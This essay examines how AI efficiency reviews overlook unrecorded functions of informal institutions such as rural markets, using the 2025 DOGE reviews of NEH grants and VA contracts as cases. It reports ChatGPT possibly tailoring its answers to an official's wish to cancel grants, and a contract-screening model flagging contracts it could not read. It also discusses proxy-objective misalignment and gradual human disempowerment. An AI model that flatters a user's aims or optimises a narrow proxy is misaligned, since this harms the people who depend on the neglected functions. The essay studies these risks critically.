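# AI efficiency optimization and the unmeasured functions of informal institutions

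## Informal institutions and the functions that records miss

An informal institution is a shared rule or practice, usually unwritten, that people enforce among themselves rather than through the state. Examples include the rules that country markets run on and the custom of helping a neighbour whose harvest has failed. Governments, aid agencies and companies often have to decide whether to keep, change or end such institutions, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help with some of those decisions. An efficiency review is an assessment that informs such a decision by scoring an institution on its recorded costs and outputs. Much of what informal institutions do for people leaves no record. An unrecorded function is a benefit that appears in none of the data available to the reviewer, and a reviewer who works only from the data in effect values it at zero.

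Country markets in China traditionally met on fixed days, from once every ten days in remote areas to every other day in the busiest places, according to Rozelle, Benzinger and Huang (2002) in *Continuity and Change in China's Rural Periodic Markets*. Suppose a clerk at one of these markets records without error how much rice and cloth changed hands, at what prices, and what each stallholder paid in fees. He does not record that a cloth seller gave a farmer trade credit, usually offered without collateral, by letting him take a bolt home and pay after the harvest. He also does not record that a mother asked a woman from across the valley about the family of a certain young man.

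The loan and the marriage inquiry are hypothetical, but villagers did exchange news in such towns. Groves (1969) quotes the sociologist C. K. Yang on their discussions of births and deaths, weddings and quarrels, the state of the crops, and strange signs in the stars. The anthropologist G. William Skinner, in *Marketing and Social Structure in Rural China* (1964), held that markets of this kind inevitably shape the social organization around them. None of this would have seemed hidden to people at the market, though the books leave it out.

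### Rules without a rulebook

In *Institutions*, the economist Douglass North (1991) defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on how people deal with one another. He includes both formal constraints, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs, traditions, taboos, sanctions and codes of conduct.

In *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*, the political scientists Helmke and Levitsky (2003) distinguish formal rules, which reach people through channels widely accepted as official, from informal rules, which people create, communicate and enforce outside those channels. They considered treating state institutions as formal and societal ones as informal, but rejected the idea because state offices have unwritten rules of their own. They also rejected defining informal rules as those with no outside enforcer, since a mafia boss enforces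 rules and few people would call a mafia a formal institution.

A habit does not pass this test. People take off their coats in a restaurant because they are warm, but they follow a rule when they take off their hats in church because others expect it. Helmke and Levitsky also distinguish the rules from the players. A kinship trade network is a group of traders linked by family, clan or ethnic ties who extend credit and trust to one another. On this view, the network is a set of players, and the institution is the understanding that a cousin's debts must be honoured.

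They then sort informal institutions by whether the formal rules work, and whether the people using the informal rule want what the formal rules would deliver. Complementary institutions fill gaps in formal rules that work, as norms of courtesy and apprenticeship do in the US Senate. Accommodating institutions soften the effects of working rules that people dislike but cannot change or openly break, as when Dutch authorities only partly enforce the law on soft drugs. Competing institutions conflict with weak formal rules, so that obeying one means breaking the other. Most civil servants in a study of Ghana, for example, believed they would lose standing in their communities if they put office rules above finding jobs for kin. Substitutive institutions do what weak formal ones should have done, like the patrols that Peruvian peasants organized when the army abandoned parts of the highlands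 during the Shining Path insurgency.

The type matters to a reviewer because ending a competing institution may be right, but ending a substitutive one removes a service that no office is ready to provide. The same practice can be both. Clientelism, the trading of favours for political support, undermines formal rules, and Helmke and Levitsky note that in some poor districts it also provides services that the state does not.

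### What an efficiency figure leaves out

Measured efficiency is recorded output divided by recorded cost. Suppose a district spends 100 a month on its market and counts the 80 it collects in fees as the output. The market scores 0.8 and looks like a loss. If the credit, news and introductions people get there are worth another 50 to them, the ratio rises to 130/100, or 1.3. But traders also spend unrecorded hours walking to market. If those hours are worth 40, the ratio falls to 130/140, or about 0.93. Gaps in the record can therefore make an arrangement look better or worse than it is, and finding an unrecorded function does not by itself justify keeping the market.

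Once someone tells a system to raise the score of 0.8, the score becomes a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything people care about.

North saw a similar gap in village trade. Where everyone knows everyone, a deal costs little to arrange. Maintaining the village may cost a great deal, but that expense is not counted in the cost of any transaction. In a modern economy, firms that charge for their services do far more of the work of securing deals. North cites an estimate that this "transaction sector" grew from 25 percent of US national product in 1870 to 45 percent in 1970. The estimate covers only the part that went through the market and could therefore be measured. Comparing a bank with a group of cousins who trust one another therefore means comparing an institution that has full accounts with one that has almost none.

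### Latent functions, embeddedness and legibility

Social scientists noticed this problem long before anyone thought of automating the review. In *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), the sociologist Robert K. Merton distinguished a practice's manifest functions, which help a group in ways its members intended, from its latent functions, which help in ways they neither intended nor recognized. His best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony. Merton argued that the ceremony gathers scattered members of the group for a common activity, which may be what holds the group together. An observer who considers only whether the ceremony brings rain, which a meteorologist can show it does not, will miss this function and call the ceremony superstition.

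Merton's industrial example is closer to an efficiency review. For about two and a half years, investigators at Western Electric's Hawthorne works studied how lighting affected output. Output rose both in the group whose lighting they changed and in the control group, where they changed nothing. They asked only later what the experiment itself had done to relations among the workers, and they began to keep a daily log of everything that happened in the room. Merton also quotes an older remark by W. I. Thomas and Florian Znaniecki that Polish peasant cooperatives, including loan and savings banks, were associations of people whose contacts went well beyond the official business.

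Latent functions can be harmful or mixed, as Muller points out in *A Mertonian Toolkit*. Unrecorded functions are a wider category than Merton's latent functions because they also include functions that people intend and recognize. The cloth seller, for example, knows that she is lending and means to do it, but her loan is missing from the data.

Embeddedness is the idea that economic life takes place inside social relations and depends on them. In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) wrote that in most societies the economy is "submerged" in social relationships, and he illustrated this with the Kula trade of western Melanesia. Islanders carry shell armbands around a ring of islands in one direction and shell necklaces in the other, each person giving to a partner on another island. An object may take ten years to complete the circuit. Many hundreds of people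 across hundreds of miles take part, and they run the system without written records or administration.

Polanyi thought modern market society had separated the economy from social relations. In *Economic Action and Social Structure*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1985) argued that earlier economies were less embedded in those relations than Polanyi claimed, and modern ones more embedded than economists allow. (In *Karl Polanyi on Economy and Society*, the economist Hodgson (2016) questions Polanyi's terms, which tied "economic" to the motive of gain and "social" to norms of reciprocity and redistribution. The cloth seller's loan could easily be both.) Granovetter's example is the diamond exchange, where merchants can seal valuable deals with a handshake because they belong to a close-knit community whose members watch one another and quickly pass on news of cheating. Much of this trade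 rests on relational contracts, agreements that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they value future dealings. Invoices record the price of the stones but not the monitoring that makes the deals possible. Granovetter also recognized that such trust creates openings for fraud, and he describes a diamond company owner who billed a finance firm for fictitious sales and then arranged the murder of an employee who had talked to investigators.

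In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes what the clerk's books can and cannot capture in terms of legibility, which is how far an outsider can read and count a society. His later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) gives the example of a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name tells residents where the road goes. An ambulance dispatcher can't rely on these names because several nearby towns have a Durham Road, so it is Route 77 on state maps.

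Scott's main case is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests would yield each year. One forester, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, sent assistants across a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree and counted the nails left over to get an inventory. Mathematicians worked out the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, and the resulting tables let an official estimate the saleable wood in a whole forest from his desk. Foresters then planted new forests to suit the tables, mostly Norway spruce or Scotch pine, all of one age and in straight rows. The first crop was a great success, but decline began with the second, and Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its production within two or three generations. He offers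 the story as a parable, so it cannot settle anything about markets, but it does show each stage at which information was lost.

Being illegible to the state has its own dangers. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), gave the example of the late Roman landlord Flavius Apion, whose hired men beat tenants who displeased him. Those tenants did not benefit from the emperor's inability to see what happened in the countryside.

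### Three reasons a function goes unrecorded

Records sometimes miss a function because nobody has priced it. Peasants fed elm leaves to their cattle and made medicines from bark, but the crown received no payment for these uses, so the revenue tables left them out. Similarly, people value the news they hear at a market, but a ledger of sales won't include it because nobody sells it.

Other functions matter only in rare bad years. A blight that kills the oaks in a mixed forest may spare the lindens, and a storm that fells the tall trees of one species will usually leave others standing. In calm years the mixture just looks untidy. Households get similar protection from risk pooling, the sharing of income so that others partly bear one family's bad year. It allows consumption smoothing, or keeping spending steady when income swings. A reviewer with three good years of data would see only the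 gifts going out. In the spruce forests, where one crop could take eighty years to mature, the damage took about a century to show clearly.

The benefit may also go to people who take no part in the transaction. When the crown sold timber to a merchant, both sides could judge the sale a success even though the villagers who had grazed animals under the old trees lost their pasture. A family that buys nothing at the market may still learn the price of rice there from a neighbour.

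These reasons overlap, since a promise to feed a cousin after a drought has no price and also goes unused in most years. Distinguishing them is still useful because their remedies differ. Estimating what people would pay helps with the unpriced benefit, but the estimate will miss the promise's value in a bad year if everyone answers in a good one, and it will miss the effects on outsiders if the surveyor questions only buyers and sellers.

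### The argument in four steps

The case for worrying about AI reviewers runs as follows:

1. Informal institutions perform valuable functions that appear in no available data.
2. AI systems that carry out or support efficiency reviews score what is in the data.
3. Arrangements with low scores then disappear, because someone closes them or backs a rival.
4. The loss is large and hard to reverse.

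Each of these four claims is empirical and could be wrong. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the whole argument has about a 41 percent chance. Only the claim about scoring is specifically about AI. The evidence for the others comes mostly from ethnography, history and development economics that predate AI reviewers, so applying it to AI reviewers is an inference.

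Some informal practices almost certainly serve functions that records miss. Scott gives the example of the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do only what the written rules require and production nearly stops, because it depended on practices that were not in the rules. This does not show that a particular market has such functions, and a clever observer can invent a use for almost any custom that has survived.

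*Seeing Like a Data Structure* (Schneier on Security, 2024) applies Scott's argument to software. In its example, a computer represents a local café as a menu, a list of reservation options and a hundred star ratings. The essay argues from examples and provides no measurements. Its claim could also fail because a language model can process complaints, interviews and field notes that an older scoring formula could not use, though only where somebody has written them down.

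An informal arrangement can survive a low score if an official overrules the score or people ignore the official, as villagers did when they kept grazing animals and taking firewood in the new German forests. But an arrangement can also disappear without anyone deciding to end it. In crowding out, an informal arrangement shrinks because a formal one has arrived.

The general evidence is most divided on whether these losses can be reversed. German foresters tried to replace what they had cleared away by putting up nesting boxes for birds and having schoolchildren tend transplanted ant colonies, with mixed results. Scholars often describe informal rules as slow to change, which suggests that they would also be slow to recover, but Helmke and Levitsky point out that Chinese foot-binding disappeared within a generation after centuries of practice. They expect informal rules that arose in response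 to formal ones to shift quickly when the formal rules change, and older customs such as kinship obligations to move more slowly. If they are right, the harm from a mistaken closure depends heavily on which kind of rule the reviewer has disrupted.

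## How an AI efficiency review works and what it leaves out

People make most of the choices in an AI efficiency review, even when the result looks automated. Someone first chooses which records to give the system, and someone then writes the question or objective. The system returns a score or label for each arrangement. An official turns these results into a list of recommendations and acts on it, with or without checking it first.

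A review can leave out a benefit because nobody recorded it, as with the cloth seller's loan, because nobody gave the record to the system, or because the system's instructions made the record irrelevant. The difference matters for judging the evidence, because in the best-documented AI reviews the mistakes mostly involved benefits that somebody had recorded.

### The humanities grants

In February 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days, in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body he had created the month before. In other orders, he told agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which pays for scholarship, archives and documentaries, staff rated the previous administration's grants as high, medium, low or "not applicable"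 for DEI and related subjects. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review.

Neither man had ever administered grants. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the federal judge McMahon (2026) recounts that they worked from a spreadsheet and looked at each project's short description, the size of the grant and whether any money remained unpaid. They did not open the applications, the staff's assessments or the projects' websites. Fox then gave the descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives one side's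 account, puts the number of descriptions at 1,162.

ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments to change their building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. It did the same for a project to digitize old medical books with movable flaps, on the ground that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts." McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is possible, but the words "at all" could have produced many of these answers by themselves, since most research about people relates to diversity in some way.

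The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, checked the list. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that funding should continue for grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component. Nobody had told him that the rationales came from ChatGPT. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and Fox sent most of the termination notices the next day. They listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. A senior official who had worked at the agency for roughly two decades could remember only "a couple" of earlier terminations.

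On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (Collins, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, 2026). The government must not reallocate the money, which came to more than $100 million, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026).

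Fox's question was about DEI, so the case is evidence of how officials can run a mass review with AI, not of how well AI measures efficiency. ChatGPT's answers may not have changed many outcomes. The plaintiffs counted 1,057 grants that NEH staff or ChatGPT had linked to DEI, which left roughly 400 without that label. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed that these were wasteful too. Even if all of the 40 or so grants they spared came from this group, about nine in ten of the unlabelled grants still ended.

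### The veterans' contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for US veterans, used AI in a contract review that came closer to an efficiency test. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the code and described it in June 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, started work for DOGE on March 17 and wrote the first version of the code the next day. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. Lavingia said nobody could review that many by hand in 30 days, and that "even then it's not really possible" with code.

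His program first sent the opening 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model to extract details such as the contract's number and total value. It then had the model judge whether the contract was "munchable," his word for one the VA could cancel. The instructions were to spare direct patient care and to mark services that VA staff could perform themselves. They included no explanation of how a VA hospital works or which contracts the law requires.

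The model wrongly valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, and public databases already held the correct figures. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

ProPublica also published an analysis of the prompts, which includes a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model filled in every field for this contract with "not found" and still labelled it munchable, on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. The program missed a benefit that was on record, since the contract called the lifts "critical safety devices." The model's default is more worrying for informal institutions. It treated a lack of evidence as a reason to cancel, and an arrangement that keeps no records will nearly always have no evidence to show.

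The model would have flagged some other contracts even if it had read them more carefully. It described one set of compliance services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but flagged them because they were administrative support. It flagged internet service as several layers removed from patient care. In both cases it had the relevant fact, but its instructions gave that fact no weight. ProPublica also found that the prompts' clarifications based on past errors dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one of these clarifications was probably added after a colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough.

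The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of those to the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. The VA released few details, so the number of matches may be higher. Officials might have ended some of the matched contracts without the tool.

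The VA said its employees review each decision several times, and Lavingia said nobody ended a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. Many VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. The Global Investigative Journalism Network notes that AI's prominent role in choosing contracts had not been disclosed. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

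Lavingia used an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. Current models can read a whole contract at once, so a similar review today could catch the ceiling lifts, but it would still miss anything nobody had written down.

The two reviews ended grants and contracts, which are formal arrangements with files, named recipients and, in the case of the grants, a court that could order the money restored. Neither review closed an informal institution such as a rural market or a kinship trade network. The claim that an AI review could do so is an inference from these cases and the theory below, with no documented example to support it.

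### Credit scores for farmers and traders

Credit scoring applies AI more directly to the people who use informal institutions. In 2012, the Kenyan phone company Safaricom and a local bank launched M-Shwari, a loan service that set credit limits partly from customers' phone and mobile money use. Apollo Agriculture, a Kenyan company that sells seed and fertilizer on credit, uses satellite images to help assess farmers. Branch, which lends through an app in Kenya and Nigeria, applies machine learning to data from applicants' smartphones.

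A system of this kind can record transfers, airtime purchases, earlier app loans and the condition of a field. Suppose a grain trader in northern Nigeria has taken sacks on credit from the same wholesaler for ten years and has always paid in cash after selling them. That record exists only in the wholesaler's memory, and phone data will not show that two cousins would cover the debt if her lorry broke down. She may look riskier to the lender than a younger trader who has borrowed and repaid small sums through an app for six months.

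Credit scoring has some advantages over the government reviews. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, so it can correct a score that predicts badly, although it learns nothing about the people it turned away. Phone data can also open up credit to people with no collateral or bank history, whom an older scoring system would have refused. And a low score does not close anything, so the wholesaler can go on lending to the trader. Any harm to their arrangement would be indirectly caused, for example if app loans drew away the wholesaler's more reliable customers.

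### Paying for what can be measured

Economists studied how measurable results attract attention long before these systems existed. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) sought to explain, among other things, why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. Their explanation depends on the worker having more than one task.

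Suppose a district hires a manager for its market. He collects fees and settles quarrels between traders, but only the fees appear in the accounts. On a fixed salary, he has no financial reason to favour either task. The district then offers him a share of the fees. He now gives up income whenever he settles a quarrel instead of collecting fees, so he spends more of his time collecting, though nobody has told him to neglect the quarrels. The larger his share, the more time he shifts. The district may therefore do better with a small share or none, even though it measures the fees accurately.

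The result holds only if the tasks compete for the manager's time and he is willing to do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. If traders refused to pay their fees until he settled their quarrels, the bonus would encourage both tasks.

A review that ranks markets by fees puts similar pressure on everyone who wants their market to stay open, including people whose markets it never closes. After Lavingia posted his code online, some VA contractors wrote to ask him how they could keep their contracts off the list. A contractor who knew that the model read only the opening pages and spared contracts for direct patient care would have had a reason to put the words "direct patient care" near the top.

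Meaning Alignment's *Coasean Compression* makes a related argument about what people buy. Customers at a neighbourhood pub pay for beer, but many of them come for familiar faces and chance meetings, which would be hard to write into a contract. The customers would have to define a good atmosphere, and someone would have to verify that the pub had provided it. The owner would be promising something he only partly controls, and its value to each customer would depend on who else came. The contract covers the beer instead, and the essay uses the term "compression" for this replacement of what the parties want with a proxy that is easier to write down and enforce.

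In a small pub, reputation and social pressure make up for what the contract omits. Other customers glare at the man who talks too loudly, and the owner would be embarrassed to let the place decline. A chain with rotating staff and anonymous customers has much less of this, but its lower costs can still let it drive out the pub. The essay offers examples but does not test the claim, and it acknowledges that the rise in loneliness it describes has many causes. Still, the four difficulties apply quite directly to a periodic market. A stall's rent is easy to specify and verify, but the likelihood that a farmer will meet the right people there is not, and no market manager could promise it.

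### What happens to the thing left out

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker may still care about the quarrels, but the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) does not. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives the machine a proxy objective that includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but they share resources, so once those resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The machine raises its proxy score as far as it can.

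Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase something the objective counts, so the process would not have settled.

A small example shows the loss this can cause. Suppose a district has ten units of money and staff time. It puts x of them into something it records and the remaining y into something it does not. The true value to residents is √x + √y, so each extra unit put into either one does less good than the one before. The system maximizes only √x.

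| Recorded use, x | Unrecorded use, y | Proxy score, √x | True value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Suppose the district starts with one unit in the recorded use. As the system moves resources there, both the score and the true value rise until the split is even, so an official who checked at that point would find that residents had gained. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. Moving the last unit adds 0.16 to the score and destroys 1.00 of unrecorded value. The district's true value ends up 29 percent below the highest it could have reached. But if the district had started with all ten units in the unrecorded use, its true value would have been 3.16 at both the start and the end, so the damage depends on the starting point.

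Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example. A website's operators value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they set its recommendation system to optimize only the first two. The overall value across all four rises at first, then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes they used as the objective.

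Their second, stronger theorem shows that, under certain conditions, pushing the proxy to its limit drives the true value below any given level. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns like those in the table help to satisfy the first condition, but y stops at zero in the table, so the loss is limited. For an informal institution, the possible loss depends largely on how far its omitted functions can fall. A village that stops passing on news loses a service, but one whose families begin to feud may be worse off than if they had never dealt with one another.

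These theorems are mathematically correct, but their assumptions will often fail in practice. Sometimes the recorded and unrecorded attributes rise together. If people exchange news only because they have come to trade, spending on trade also produces news. Suppose each unit put into x also adds a unit of y without using more of the budget. A system that maximizes √x then puts all ten units into x, which gives a true value of √10 + √10, or 6.32, and is exactly what residents would want.

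Because trade and news go together, using trade as a proxy does no harm while the reviewer is only deciding how much to spend on the market. But a reviewer who closes the market because its trade looks too small also ends the exchange of news, which makes a mistaken closure more harmful.

The model also assumes that the machine keeps optimizing, so the theorems do not directly describe a single pass through a list of grants, which is a much cruder process. A system that resets budgets every year comes closer to the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person can gain if the machine holds the omitted attributes fixed, or if it changes the world slowly and people revise its objective along the way. Revision helps only if people look at what the objective omits. At the VA, the revisions that ProPublica could trace to past errors all pushed the tool to flag more contracts.

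An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal gives a large reward, M, but is followed by a very long wait. If the objective mistakenly gives M/20 for each step spent at a stage on the way to the goal, a system earns more on average by staying there than by collecting the occasional M, so it never goes on to the goal. The example is stylized, but savings can be an intermediate stage of this kind. The American Council of Learned Societies' brief describes Cavanaugh reporting the total savings from terminations to DOGE's leaders every week. Cancelling a grant increases that total immediately, whether or not anyone later puts the money to better use.

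### Would a human reviewer do better?

Both 2025 cases support the objection that human reviewers have the same blind spots. Cavanaugh read the same short descriptions that Fox gave to ChatGPT and testified that he thought they were thorough. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants." At the VA, before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to save a contract sometimes had to justify it in 255 characters or fewer, and one recalled having only a few hours to respond. The German foresters had similar blind spots without AI, using nails and printed tables.

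Neither case included a comparable review without AI, so the cases cannot show how much difference AI made. NEH staff did rate many of the same grants, and ChatGPT linked some to DEI that the staff had marked as not applicable. But the staff were looking for grants that promoted DEI, while Fox asked ChatGPT whether grants related to DEI at all.

Special concern about AI therefore has to be justified by the effects of faster, more uniform reviews that involve fewer people, rather than by the blind spots themselves.

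Speed is the clearest change. Fox and Cavanaugh first met the NEH's leaders on March 12, and by April 3 nearly all of the grants were gone. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall. People chose to hurry, but software made it much easier. Cheaper reviews will probably also make it worthwhile to examine arrangements that were once too small to bother with. A ministry that could never have sent an inspector to every village market could ask a model to score all of them in an afternoon.

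When districts all rely on the same system, their mistakes happen together, even if the average number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose a hundred districts each review one market, and each has a 10 percent chance of closing its market wrongly. If the districts err independently, they will wrongly close about ten markets, and many of the traders can walk to the next town. Now suppose all hundred rely on one system, which has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that condemns every market. The average loss is still ten markets, but it now comes from a 10 percent chance of losing all hundred. If that happens, the traders have no nearby market to move to, and officials can't look at a surviving market to see what the others used to provide.

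A shared flaw is easier to correct once someone finds it, because one change to the instructions fixes it in every later review. AI reviews can also leave better evidence than a committee does. Fox's spreadsheets kept a written rationale for each grant, so lawyers could later show McDonald individual entries and get him to agree that some of them made no sense. But the lawyers first had to obtain the spreadsheets. The government initially gave the court 27 documents, none mentioning ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

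### Officials who can object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the most general argument about having fewer people in the process. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human workers, soldiers and taxpayers and so cannot neglect them entirely. If AI takes over the work, these systems will need people less, and people may then find them harder to steer. The paper concludes that this process could permanently disempower humanity, and possibly end in extinction, without a sudden takeover.

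Kulveit and colleagues' account of government bears most directly on efficiency reviews. Officials apply rules with discretion, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. An AI system under its owner's control applies a policy more consistently and does not resist on grounds of conscience. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this has benefits, including less petty corruption. An official who grew up near a village market and knows that his aunt borrows from the cloth seller might quietly leave an order to close it in a drawer. He might equally keep a useless market open because his cousin collects the fees.

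The NEH case gives this argument only partial support. A human official objected in writing before the terminations, but this made no difference because he believed that DOGE had the final say. A court reversed the decision more than a year later. An official's knowledge protects an institution only if he has the power to act on it, and a government can take that power away without using AI.

The long-run forecast is much less certain than the point about officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. The point about officials does not depend on that assumption, since the VA's tool ran on a model that was already out of date.

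In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey claim that the way AI systems are built causes harm even when people use them as intended. In their view, people who hand over skilled work to these systems lose the skill. The systems also remove the moments in a decision when someone would have stopped to think or disagree, and they isolate people from one another, which deprives an institution of the solidarity it needs to argue and adapt.

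The first two mechanisms resemble what happened at the NEH, where two men with a spreadsheet ended grants that expert panels had approved. But the expertise had not eroded, because the staff were still there with their own ratings, and DOGE overrode them. Hartzog and Silbey's description of AI systems as "a death sentence for civic institutions" goes far beyond anything that case could establish.

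Their examples are also the rule of law, universities, the press and democracy, which have professional roles and formal procedures that software might take over. A periodic market has few such roles or procedures. Their claim about isolation applies to it most naturally. If a farmer can get prices, credit and buyers through his phone, he has fewer reasons to go to the market. This crowding out could empty a market even if every reviewer had voted to keep it.

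## What rural markets do besides exchanging goods

How much people would lose if a market emptied depends on what they did there besides buying and selling. The fullest account comes from G. William Skinner, who went to Sichuan, in south-west China, as a graduate student in 1949. He stayed near the market town of Gaodianzi for two and a half months, until the Communists took over the area and asked him to leave. The army confiscated his research materials, but he had already sent some of his notes out of the country, and editors published them after his death as *Rural China on the Eve of Revolution* (2016). For *Marketing and Social Structure in Rural China*, he also interviewed emigrants and collected figures from gazetteers, the handbooks that Chinese counties compiled about themselves.

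### Eighteen villages and a town

Skinner first explained why a market would meet only every few days. Farming households bought so little that a daily market would have needed customers from a very wide area, whereas a market that met every fifth day needed only a fifth as many villages. If villages are evenly spread, cutting the area to a fifth divides the longest walk by √5, or about 2.2. In the most common kind of market area, the farthest villager walked about 4.5 kilometres, compared with about 10 for a daily market with the same trade at each session. Peddlers who could not find enough customers in one town made a living by travelling between several.

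The towns formed a hierarchy. At a standard market, a farming household could sell its surplus and buy everything it ordinarily needed. Intermediate markets also offered goods for the local gentry, such as books and fine cloth, and central markets handled wholesale trade with the cities. Most standard market towns had ties to two or three intermediate towns. Schedules usually followed the ten-day divisions of the lunar month, so a "3-6-9" market met on the 3rd, 6th, 9th, 13th and so on.

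Some of these schedules serve a purpose even though they look poorly planned. When a new market opened at Chuanpengsi, in Sichuan, the neighbouring markets met on 1-4-7, 2-5-8, 3-6-9 and 1-5-8. Its founders chose 2-5-8, the same days as one neighbour and two of the same days as another, to avoid the 1-4-7 and 3-6-9 markets, which were intermediate markets that traders also needed to attend. The other clashes hardly mattered, since villagers seldom used a second standard market. A trader based in the intermediate town of Zhonghe could visit six standard markets in ten days and still be home for all three of its market days. A reviewer might easily mistake two neighbouring markets with the same days for duplicates, but closing one would take a day's sales from every trader who stopped there.

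Skinner argued that a peasant's social world was the whole area served by his standard market, and that anthropologists had misled themselves by studying single villages. He called the people of such an area a standard marketing community. A typical one had about 1,500 households, or a little over 7,000 people, in some 18 villages spread over 50 square kilometres.

Gaodianzi's community was unusually large, with 2,500 households, but Skinner's host, a 45-year-old farmer he calls Mr Lin, was on nodding terms with almost every adult in it. Lin knew things about families on the far side of town that, Skinner thought, few Americans would know about their next-door neighbours. The people he did not know were mostly newcomers living along the highway.

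Skinner explained that by the age of fifty an ordinary farmer there had been to market more than 3,000 times. Almost everyone spent an hour in a teahouse before going home, and good manners required those already seated to invite anyone from the community who walked in to join them.

Villagers used this knowledge in many ways. A mother looking for a daughter-in-law could consider girls from all 18 villages, because she or a matchmaker at one of the teahouses knew something about each family. She rarely knew enough about families farther away, so peasants tended to marry within the marketing community. A man who needed a lump sum could look beyond his own village for members for a rotating credit society, in which people pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. Shops gave credit to regular customers. Members of the gentry settled quarrels between people from different villages at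 their usual teahouse tables. Carpenters and livestock breeders also held association meetings in teahouses.

Not all of these functions were benign. In Gaodianzi, a secret society's lodge controlled the market, kept the jobs of weighing pigs and measuring grain for its own members, and took a share of their fees. Markets also sometimes spread unreliable news. C. K. Yang, whom Groves quotes, wrote that in times of war and banditry "from the markets wild rumours fly."

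It is also hard to tell how much of Lin's knowledge came from the market. He is a single case, and Skinner generalizes from him only on the condition that he was typical. Away from the highway, more than 95 percent of households consisted entirely of people born locally, so Lin would have learned a good deal about such families through relatives and work even if he had never gone to town. Skinner notes that social knowledge builds up only to the extent that households stay in place. A market in a district with many migrants might meet just as often but produce much less of it.

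### Why people haggle

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought that two bazaar habits an efficiency expert would want to correct helped people get information. Buyers argue at length over a price that a label could have given them, and they return the next week to the same seller without checking whether the stall opposite is cheaper. In a chapter of *Peddlers and Princes* on the bazaar of a town in East Java, Geertz described haggling as partly "a means of communicating economic information." The political scientist Pepinsky (2016), in *Transactions Costs in Strange Places*, identified the passage as a description of transaction costs, the costs of arranging a deal.

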